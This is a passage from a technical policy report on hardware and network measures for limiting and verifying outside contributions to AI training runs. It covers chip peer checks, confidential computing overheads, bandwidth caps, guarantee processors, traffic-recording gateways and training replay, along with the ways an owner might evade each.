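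The products use several of the pieces a peer check needs. The GPU and the virtual machine use SPDM, an industry standard for authenticating devices and exchanging keys, to set up an encrypted session. The glossary in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, also lists IDE, the standard for encrypting a PCIe link in hardware, and TDISP, which covers securely attaching a device to a virtual machine.

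Encryption between GPUs is newer. O'Gara and colleagues noted that the H100 could encrypt PCIe traffic, and expected that protecting several GPUs together would also require encrypting NVLink. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, supports NVLink encryption. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained models on eight B200s in one server with every link between them encrypted.

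Support for traffic between servers, where different makers' chips usually connect, is less developed. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported that NVIDIA's confidential mode worked only within one server and blocked other makers' devices from reading GPU memory directly. They expected NVIDIA to change this to make confidential computing efficient across servers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which they consider structurally harder to protect.

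Ordinary network encryption can cover some of the gap. MACsec encrypts Ethernet traffic between neighbouring devices, and IPsec encrypts it from one end of a connection to the other. But the network's operator decides which devices get keys, so an owner who wants to include an unattested server can give it one.

### Measured and estimated overheads

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, compared the same server with confidential computing on and off.

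| Activity | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Running a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | about 1.5% lower throughput |
| Running the same model on eight GPUs | about 3% lower throughput |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% overhead |
| Launching one kernel on a GPU | 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45 |
| Copying large blocks between GPU and host | about 10 GB/s at most |

The figures for running a model assume well-configured software. Losses reached 30% to 40% with unsuitable settings, or in tasks with long prompts and short answers. In the single-GPU case, this was mainly because confidential mode made the software wait at every step for the new token to be copied back to the host.

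The training overhead comes entirely from encrypted collectives. The tests used methods that exchange a lot of data inside the server, including eight-way tensor parallelism. Traffic between servers is usually much lighter, so encrypting only that traffic should add less overhead. Encrypting only that traffic would be enough for a peer check if a secure enclosure kept the owner from changing the chips inside each server.

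Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. Encrypting an H100's 900 GB a second of NVLink traffic would use about 3% of the chip's computing power. By the same method, encrypting a 400-gigabit network card's 50 GB a second would use about 0.2%. These estimates leave out the time that chips spend waiting for data, which may be why the measured training overhead is so much higher.

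Slow copying through the host could slow training more than encryption on the links. In the B200 server, the host's CPU encrypted the copies in software, using about one core per GPU. If network cards cannot read GPU memory directly, all traffic between servers must go through the host in this way. Suppose the 1,024 H100s in the earlier example had the same 10 GB/s limit, with each copy of the 100-billion-weight model spread over 32 chips. Each chip would send about 12 GB of gradients per step, which would take 1.2 seconds. Direct transfers over a 400-gigabit card would take a quarter of a second. If these transfers did not overlap with computation, copying through the host would lengthen the 5.9-second step by about a sixth.

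Compliant owners would bear this 10–13% overhead on every run. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical conditions, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level support, so an overhead this large would need high-level support. A cheating owner would gain about the same percentage in speed by adding 512 A100s to 1,024 H100s.

### Protecting the owner and binding the owner

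Confidential computing protects customers from the operator of the machine they rent. The customer checks the machine's attestation before sending data and decides for itself what to trust. In the two-building case, one company is both customer and operator. It has no reason to distrust itself, so it can run the governed chips with confidential mode off or give the keys to its own unattested servers.

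An owner can turn off confidential mode by changing a setting on each GPU and starting an ordinary virtual machine. Asad and Grunseid did this for half their measurements, and the same GPUs then ran at full speed without encryption. A customer who insists on attestation would notice the change, but nothing in the chip prevents it.

A governed chip would have to keep the peer check on permanently, take its list of acceptable makers from the regulator, and stop or slow down if the owner removed the check. CNAS (2024) sketched a security module that could provide part of this. It would block a chip that lacked valid, up-to-date firmware or, where the rules required one, an operating licence. The firmware could then enforce limits on how the owner used the chip. Makers might be able to reuse some of the encryption hardware from current products, but they would have to give control of it to someone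 other than their customer.

### The fixed set and the adjustable cap

In 2024, researchers at the RAND Corporation led by Gabriel Kulp proposed the fixed set, which limits full-speed communication to a pre-authorised group of chips. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the chips in the group test for changes, such as modified firmware or an additional chip, and shut down if they find any. Each chip only has to recognise a short list of peers rather than evaluate every possible one.

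The short list is also a weakness because chips in large clusters fail often and owners have to keep replacing them. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether anyone can update the list securely. An easy way to add replacements may also let owners add extra chips. Ansari rates chip-level networking limits as speculative, the lowest of his four grades of feasibility. NVLink already provides fast communication within a group, but he notes that no chip yet restricts communication outside it.

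O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap. Each chip checks its peers' cryptographic identities and communicates with no more than a set number of them. Only a regulator or another trusted body can raise that number. Adjusting the cap allows for repairs and lets the limit differ between owners, but an attacker could try to raise it by sending the chips a false instruction.

A cap on direct peers does not limit the size of a cluster. In a ring all-reduce, each chip communicates with only two others, however long the ring is. Each stage of a pipeline likewise communicates only with its neighbours. To limit the whole run, the chips or an outside service would have to follow the connections from one chip to the next and count every chip they reach. Petrie and Aarne's protocol makes this possible because the owner has to declare the full network before the chips exchange keys.

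O'Gara and colleagues suggest controlling the keys to encrypted traffic because each device can observe so little on its own. If every high-performance chip encrypts everything it sends, whoever distributes the keys can limit how many chips join. Encryption also protects the model from theft, which would give developers their own reason to want the hardware. Chips without that hardware could instead face occasional authentication challenges at random times, though this would be less secure.

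### The guarantee processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious proposal, known as flexHEGs. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor. Ideally, all data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which would also hold the encryption keys. The guarantee processor would then control which peers the AI chip could reach, without relying on the AI chip's own software.

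The guarantee processor could also keep a signed record of how much computation went into each gradient and send it with the data. A group of chips could add up these records and report only that a model's computation stayed below a limit. A governed chip that accepted data only with such a record would exclude unattested contributions from the direct exchange, and the total would include every governed chip that took part.

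The rules could change over time. Guarantee processors might have to install an update every three months or so to keep the AI chip working, and either the owner, a government or a group of states could control the updates. If a licence expired, the chip could fall back to a basic rule that allowed only small clusters with little bandwidth to the outside. Owners could also use the system only to prove claims about their work, with no enforcement.

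Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules. They think that strong physical security and good verification methods could take several years to develop, and that early devices would probably need occasional inspections. They also acknowledge that guarantee processors can't trace the origin of data from outside the system. For example, a developer could train parts of a larger model separately, and the chips would treat each part as a complete model.

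The position of the guarantee processor determines how much traffic it has to handle. According to Petrie and Aarne, an H100 exchanges about 3,000 GB a second with its memory, 900 GB a second over NVLink, and 128 GB a second over PCIe. A guarantee processor in the NIC would handle the least traffic but would miss anything sent over NVLink. One close to the AI chip would handle more, but might need an upgrade with each new chip generation. Ansari notes that the published literature has not established how much handling all of a chip's traffic would slow the chip down.

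### Chips already sold and chips from rival makers

Accelerators older than the H100 lack confidential computing. Petrie and Aarne estimate that makers would need one to four years to add new hardware to all leading designs, and that the old generation would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. In total, the old generation would remain useful for 3.7 to 7.9 years after makers start work. In the meantime, a governed chip could refuse to train with an older one, but the older chips could still train with one another.

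The refusal would also affect legitimate clusters. Guo and colleagues' cluster of H100s and A100s could not run if the H100s rejected every chip without a certificate. Li and colleagues' reinforcement learning system used chips from three makers, and Decoupled DiLoCo merges weights on ordinary CPUs. Every training run also reads data from storage servers, which are not accelerators. A workable rule would need exceptions for such devices, but if an exempt device cannot authenticate itself, the owner could connect anything in its place.

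A regulator could reduce the disruption by putting an attesting NIC in front of each older server and sealing the two together. The governed chips would then recognise the server as part of the scheme, and any limit on the run could include its chips. Doing this for thousands of servers would be a large project, and it could cover only those the regulator knew about.

Rival makers would have to agree on certificates, message formats and encryption, and accept one another's chips. O'Gara and colleagues list how to securely identify different makers' devices as an open question. If the scheme covered only NVIDIA, governed NVIDIA chips would reject every Huawei chip, including those whose owners followed the rules. If the scheme covered both, each side would rely on the other's maker to certify only chips that enforced the rules. A maker under government pressure could issue valid certificates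 for chips that didn't enforce them.

Petrie and Aarne suggest ways to reduce this dependence. Each party could monitor production and publish its own table of chip keys, so that outsiders could look for discrepancies. Manufacturers in different countries could also supply three guarantee processors for the same device, which would act on their majority vote. Both ideas require rivals to give each other considerable access to chip production.

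### Tampering

A peer check needs stronger physical security than many other controls on chips, because breaking it on a few chips may be enough to get around it. O'Gara and colleagues point out that in data parallelism a small number of compromised devices could pass averaged gradients between two supposedly separate clusters. If each chip instead needs a licence to operate, an attacker has to defeat the mechanism on every chip.

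In the two-building case, one compromised server might be enough to relay all the traffic between them, judging by bandwidth alone. Ordinary data parallelism across all 13,000 chips would need about 1,400 gigabits a second between the buildings. The server would have to receive that much from each building and send that much to each, for a total of 2,800 gigabits a second in each direction. Eight 400-gigabit network cards can carry 3,200.

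*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes making each chip much harder to modify by distributing thousands of small security blocks through it. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as addition or message routing, and works only with a recent licence. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. However, Petrie's main goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips, and a modification cost per chip that is high enough to do this could still be affordable for someone who needs only eight. The blocks check whether their own chip has permission to run, so a peer check would have to be added to the design.

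Secure enclosures have a similar limit. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably compromise the best current ones, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. They know of four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware, and no one has publicly broken any of them. AI chips are harder to enclose than small cryptographic devices because they give off more heat, up to 1,200 watts for a B200. A larger enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to develop, but opening one would give an attacker access to many chips.

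Ansari argues that the realistic standard is evidence of tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than hardware that nobody can break. For a peer check, this would mean that inspectors could find the compromised server and the regulator could revoke its certificates. The check's value would then depend on how soon inspectors found the server, because an owner who ran the relay undetected for the several months of a large training run would already have the model.

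### Existing law

Ansari's review of the rules in April 2026 describes no law that requires a chip to check its peers. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but relies on the figures they report. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting requirement for cloud clusters that exceeded both 10²⁰ operations a second and 100 gigabits a second of network bandwidth, but a new order revoked it in January 2025. US export controls restrict who may buy advanced chips but not what a buyer may connect them to. The agency that administers those controls has requested comment on limiting how fast a chip can communicate outside a pre-authorised group.

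## Limiting the traffic that leaves through the host

A peer check leaves a slower path open, because a governed chip still has to send data to its host. The owner controls the host and can pass on anything it can read. The host receives text for users, logs for finding faults, and checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model that let a run resume after a failure.

A designer could cap the amount of data on the slower path, encrypt the data so the host cannot read it, or record it for inspectors. A cap is the simplest option, and the US government has already asked for comments on one.

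### One cap for a pod or one for each chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, asked for technical ways to stop buyers from combining many chips to train large models in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It suggested that it could exempt chips with such a safeguard from the controls. It gave the cap as an example, describing a product with CPUs, network cards and up to 256 accelerators that could exchange data with anything outside it at no more than 1 GB a second.

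The limit applies to the whole product, or pod, not to each chip. The host CPUs are inside the pod, so the limit also covers data they relay. It has to apply in "at least one" direction, so a pod could comply by restricting either what it sends or what it receives.

Later descriptions are less clear. Ansari describes the proposal as restricting communication between chips to under 1 GB a second outside a pre-authorised pod, which could mean 1 GB a second for each chip or for the whole pod. Suppose the 1,024 governed H100s from the earlier example form one pod and train the same model, with 200 GB of weights. With a limit of 1 GB a second per chip, the pod could send all the weights in 0.2 seconds. A training step takes 5.9 seconds, so the owner could exchange gradients with unattested chips at every step and lose little speed. With a limit of 1 GB a second for the whole pod, each exchange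 would take 200 seconds, or 34 times as long as a step.

Pods of 256 chips would divide the governed cluster itself into four parts, which could exchange data only through the same narrow connection. That suited BIS, which wanted chips that buyers could not use to train large models at all. A treaty that let governed clusters train large models but kept other chips out would need bigger pods. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* also lists fixed sets and bandwidth limits as possible conditions for exporting chips.

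### How low the cap would have to be

A pod-wide cap of 1 GB a second makes ordinary data parallelism impractical, but it may not affect low-communication training. The DiLoCo paper introduced that method a month after BIS asked for comments. Suppose the owner adds a second group of 512 smuggled H100s, and the two groups combine their weights every 100 steps. The governed chips alone would need 590 seconds for those steps, and the two groups together would need 393 seconds.

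If all the chips stop training during the 200-second exchange, the total is 593 seconds and the owner gains nothing from the extra chips. If they keep training, the exchange fits within the 393 seconds of training and the owner keeps the full gain in speed. The islands could also shorten the exchange to 50 seconds by sending 4 bits per weight instead of 16.

When training continues during the exchange, a cap cancels the gain only if the exchange takes at least 590 seconds. For 200 GB, that means a cap of at most about 0.34 GB a second for the whole pod. The table shows how this threshold falls when the islands compress their updates or exchange them less often.

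| How the islands send their updates | Size of one exchange | Cap that cancels the gain, exchange every 100 steps | Cap that cancels the gain, exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per weight | 200 GB | 340 MB/s | 68 MB/s |
| 4 bits per weight | 50 GB | 85 MB/s | 17 MB/s |
| Compression used for Covenant-72B | 2.7 GB | 4.6 MB/s | 0.9 MB/s |

These thresholds favour the owner because they leave out any loss of model quality. Experiments have shown that islands can apply an update a few steps late without much harm, but a transfer that lasts the whole interval would delay the update by 100 steps or more. The Covenant-72B team exchanged updates every 30 steps, so the last figure in the table combines two savings that the team did not test together.

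Reinforcement learning needs even less bandwidth. In the earlier example, sending the changed weights took about 1.3 MB a second in one direction, and sending the rollouts took about 1.5 MB a second in the other. If the rule limited only incoming data, even full copies of the weights could leave without delay.

### Inference and checkpoints under a cap

A cap of 340 or even 85 MB a second is far above the rate at which a model reads and writes text. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 128 H100s running a 405-billion-parameter model take in about 85 KB of tokens a second, which comes to 0.68 MB a second for 1,024 chips.

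A commercial service that streams its answers adds about 200 bytes of formatting to each token, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). At the paper's rate for a busy cluster, 2,000 tokens a second per chip, 1,024 chips would send about 410 MB a second, more than any cap in the table allows. The operator could avoid this by adding the formatting on a server outside the pod, since the tokens alone, at 17 bits each, would need 4.4 MB a second.

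That is nearly as much as the 4.6 MB a second cap that would cancel the gain from heavily compressed updates. For a pod this large, a cap low enough to stop the most efficient low-communication training could also restrict ordinary inference. Smaller pods would widen the gap, because inference traffic grows with the number of chips in a pod, while the size of a weight update depends only on the model and the compression.

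Checkpoints are harder to fit under a cap. A checkpoint of the 100-billion-weight model, including the optimiser's data, might take up 1 TB. Cankaya and colleagues cite Meta's rate of about one unexpected failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, which would mean one every two days for 1,024 chips. If storage is outside the pod, reloading 1 TB at 85 MB a second takes 3.3 hours, so the cluster would lose about 7% of its time. At 4.6 MB a second, reloading would take 60 hours, longer than the average time between failures.

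An operator could avoid the delay by keeping the storage inside the pod. Inspectors would then have to make sure that nobody removed the drives.

Some users could accept very restricted connections. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that operators could use proven technology to build data centres with limited connectivity and fixed software. It recommends these data centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, since the restrictions make them unsuitable for general use.

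### A cap in the network equipment

Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Their analysis, which MIRI researchers first published in 2024 and posted again in 2025, examines a cap built into the network equipment instead of the chips. They derived an illustrative limit from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B:

1. They chose pods of 128 H100s, the number that held one copy of the model during most of its pretraining.
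2. With ordinary data parallelism, each pod would send and receive 812 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB a second in each direction.
3. To allow for low-communication training, they assumed that pods could exchange 100 times less data, 100 times less often. This reduced the requirement to 13.1 MB a second.
4. They estimated that a pod doing inference would need 85 KB a second.
5. They set the cap at 125 KB a second (1 megabit) in each direction, slightly above what inference needs and about 100 times below what low-communication training needs.

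At this cap, an exchange that the pods could otherwise spread over about 10 minutes would take 18 hours. Scher and Thiergart also checked pipeline parallelism, with a model designed to send unusually little data between stages. Even if the pods compressed that data 100-fold, they could process only 1,250 tokens a second, about 1/2,000 of the rate of Meta's cluster.

The equipment would have a slow setting and a fast one, and inspectors would check the setting through visits and security cameras. They would not need to see the owner's code, data or weights. The method would work with chips already in use, because the limit is in the network, not the chip. However, inspectors would have to confirm that the pods had no other connection to the outside.

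Loading the Llama model at 125 KB a second would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing the fast setting occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Pods could also combine weights during these periods, but with 6.2-second steps that would happen only about once every 28,000 steps. In tests of DiLoCo-style training, even 1,000 steps between exchanges harmed training.

Their cap severely limits some kinds of inference. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip, a pod would need 0.54 MB a second, more than four times the limit. Scher and Thiergart think operators could compress text to less than one bit per token, which would reduce this to about 32 KB a second. They don't offer a similar solution for images, audio and video. A whole pod could send only one 1 MB image every eight seconds, so they suggest restricting many pods to text and inspecting the others more closely.

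The cap also lets in text that unattested chips generated. A pod needs only about 45 KB of tokens a second to train at full speed, so training data could arrive nearly three times as fast as the pod could use it. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that their limit might do little if generating synthetic data came to dominate the cost of training. The cap would slow reinforcement learning more, because sending 2 GB of changed weights would take 4.4 hours, compared with 25 minutes for a full training step in the earlier example.

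### Training on many small sites

Two years later, another MIRI researcher simulated a developer that trains for up to two years on many unregistered sites instead of a large cluster (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). Each site has no more computing power than 16 H100s. An international agreement that MIRI researchers had proposed would require registration above that size. Each site has an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits (12.5 MB) a second with a delay of 100 milliseconds.

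The simulation multiplies the computation performed by several penalties:

*η* = *η_H* × *η_comp* × *η_rep* × *η_act*

- *η_H* covers the drift between copies of the model as they train separately. For a model with 250 billion weights and 50 steps between exchanges, it is about 0.91.
- *η_comp* covers compression of the updates and is 0.99 at the default setting of 150-fold, based on Covenant-72B.
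- *η_rep* covers the loss from averaging many copies. It ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 and is the largest penalty in most of the simulated runs.
- *η_act* covers compressed activations and pipeline delays, and applies only when several sites share one copy of the model.

When the sites have too little memory for a model of the best size, the developer also has to train a smaller model for longer, which uses computation less efficiently.

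Rahman found that hardware costing $1.6 million could reach 10²⁴ operations, measured as the computation a single cluster would need for the same training. The cost rose to $31 million for 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶. After the penalty for model size, however, the 10²⁶ run was worth only about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations of well-planned training in one cluster. A developer could therefore exceed a legal threshold without matching the best models trained with the same computation.

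Reducing the bandwidth raised the cost of a 10²⁵-operation run, as the table shows.

| Bandwidth at each site | Number of sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit/s | 16 | $12.9 million |
| 100 megabits/s | 34 | $30.7 million |
| 30 megabits/s | 168 | $118.6 million |
| 10 megabits/s | 3,082 | $2.79 billion |

The slowest case produces a better model than the others because groups of sites share a larger model, so part of the extra time goes toward improving quality. The delay on the connection had no significant effect.

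Rahman still advises against bandwidth caps. Regulators could not easily slow the connections of sites they had not found, and slowing everyone's internet access would be an extreme burden. Rahman instead recommends a chip registry with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections, and registration of sites with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory. The memory rule would raise the cost of a 10²⁵-operation run by about half. Without it, a developer could choose chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed and fit much larger models at each site.

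This objection to caps is weaker in the two-building case. Scher and Thiergart's cap applies to pods that inspectors can visit, and they can visit the governed building. Limiting that building's connection would slow the exchange however fast the second building's connection was. The limit would have to be well below 100 megabits a second, because at that speed a heavily compressed update to the 100-billion-weight model would take less than four minutes. The penalties would also be much smaller than in Rahman's simulation, because there would be only two copies of the model and each building would have ample memory. Rahman warns that owners could add old, unregistered chips to new, tracked ones to exceed a limit on computation.

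The simulation's exact figures are uncertain. It extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model to as many as 250 times more copies. A more cautious assumption about compressed activations reduced the quality-adjusted computation of a 2,000-site run by 49%. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough good training data.

### Whether better training methods will defeat caps

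*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects only modest near-term benefits from fixed sets and bandwidth limits. It warns that they may quickly become less effective, because newer training methods reach similar performance with much less bandwidth. Ansari repeats the warning and finds no quantitative study of which limits would prevent frontier training while allowing legitimate high-performance computing. Scher and Thiergart's calculation fills only part of this gap, since text inference is the only legitimate use it covers in detail.

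Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic. They think training methods are unlikely to improve enough to need as little bandwidth as text inference, although regulators may have to lower the cap over time. Results from large models fit their view so far. They allowed for a 10,000-fold reduction in traffic compared with 16-bit data parallelism, and Covenant-72B achieved about 2,200-fold. Their cap adds a further 100-fold margin, while BIS's limit has no such margin because low-communication training can already work within it.

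### Encrypting checkpoints

The simplest way to reduce the burden of a cap on checkpoints is to exempt data that only governed chips can read. A governed chip could encrypt a checkpoint before giving it to the host, with keys available only to other governed chips. The host could then store or move the checkpoint at full speed, and the cap would apply only to readable data.

The owner's program decides what to store where, so the chip could not reliably distinguish weights from other numbers and would have to encrypt all outgoing data above a small allowance. Developers could still run the finished model on other governed chips, but without a special release they could not run it elsewhere or study its weights freely on ordinary computers. Current confidential computing doesn't impose this restriction, because the owner's virtual machine can read the data.

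Encryption also does not control what enters the cluster. A chip could require checkpoints to carry another governed chip's signature, but it would have to accept unsigned text and images as training data. A guarantee processor could enforce both rules and limit how much unsigned data enters the chip. Text takes up little space, so a limit could allow all the training data the chip needs, whoever wrote it, while excluding all but the most compressed weight updates.

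### Recording traffic at the edge of the data centre

Inspectors could allow fast connections if they could later check what data had crossed them. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway on every cable between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. The gateway computes a hash of the data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and sends only the hash to the inspectors, while the owner keeps the data.

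An inspector can later choose a hash and require the owner to send the matching data to a secure verification facility. The facility repeats the declared computation and checks that it gives the recorded output, without showing the data to the inspector. Both sides can monitor the gateway through devices that split the light in its optical cables, so neither has to trust a processor supplied by the other.

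In the two-building case, the gateway would record weights leaving the governed cluster and updates returning to it. Outgoing weights and incoming text could both look like ordinary business traffic, but the owner would find it harder to explain regular incoming weight updates.

Cankaya and colleagues focus on results leaving a data centre and do not restrict hidden information in what enters it. They leave the search for undeclared chips to others and assume that inspectors have found every connection. Because a repeated computation can differ slightly from the original, a model's answers can still carry some hidden information. They consider this the main remaining weakness.

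A cap would make the traffic easier to record. A single 100-gigabit link at full speed carries about 1.1 PB a day, all of which the owner would have to store. With a cap of 85 MB a second, the total would be about 7 TB a day.

### Replaying part of a training run

An inspector could also check whether the governed chips' own work explains how the model changed. Ansari describes proof-of-learning, in which a developer regularly saves the weights and a list of the training data used. A verifier can start from one saved copy, repeat the training steps and compare the result with the next copy. Yonadav Shavit has proposed that the chips' firmware record hashes of the weights during training, which would make it harder for the owner to invent a false training history afterwards.

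In the earlier example of a single weight, the governed island lowered it from 1.00 to 0.90, and averaging with the unattested island gave 0.92. When an inspector repeats the governed chips' steps, the weight ends at 0.90 instead of 0.92. The owner has to explain the difference by declaring another input, and the inspector can ask which chips produced that input.

If the islands combined weights every 100 steps, every stretch of 100 steps would include an outside update, so inspectors would need to repeat only a few stretches. Each would take about 10 minutes on a cluster like the original. But saving a 1 TB checkpoint every 100 steps would produce about 150 TB of records a day.

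The same check would help with training in sequence, because inspectors could also require a record of how the owner trained the starting weights.

Replaying a run would not reveal who generated its training text. A verifier could repeat every step perfectly using rollouts from unattested chips.

Rounding makes the comparison harder because the small differences it causes grow as training continues. Cankaya and colleagues report that many systems for running models already give identical results when the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. For training on thousands of chips to give identical results, the collectives must also add numbers in the same order. A verifier with a smaller cluster or another maker's chips would have to allow for some difference. Scher and Thiergart think that setting up a facility that rival states both trust would be a major undertaking in itself.

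### What exists today

No one has built a complete system for limiting or checking outside contributions to a training run, although some of the parts are in commercial use.

| Safeguard | Stage of development |
|---|---|
| Cap enforced by the chips | BIS asked for proposals in 2023; Ansari rates the idea as speculative |
| Cap in network equipment | Proposal using mostly existing technology; Scher and Thiergart estimated less than two years of development |
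| Gateway that records traffic | Software simulation at about 39 megabits a second; Cankaya and colleagues have not built the hardware |
| Guarantee processor | Published designs; Ansari says it still needs research and development |
| Replayable training record | Research protocols; Ansari gives it the same rating |

The gateway may be the quickest to demonstrate. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could do it in a few months, and note that financial regulators and military networks already use similar components. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding secure processors and enclosures to existing chips would take one to three years, and that replacing most of those chips with new, more secure ones would take two to five.

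*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticises existing proposals for requiring regulators to know in advance which channel a violator will use. Rules for the path through the host have the same problem. A cap on network cards does not stop someone from carrying data out of the building on a drive, and a gateway does not record traffic on a cable that inspectors have missed.
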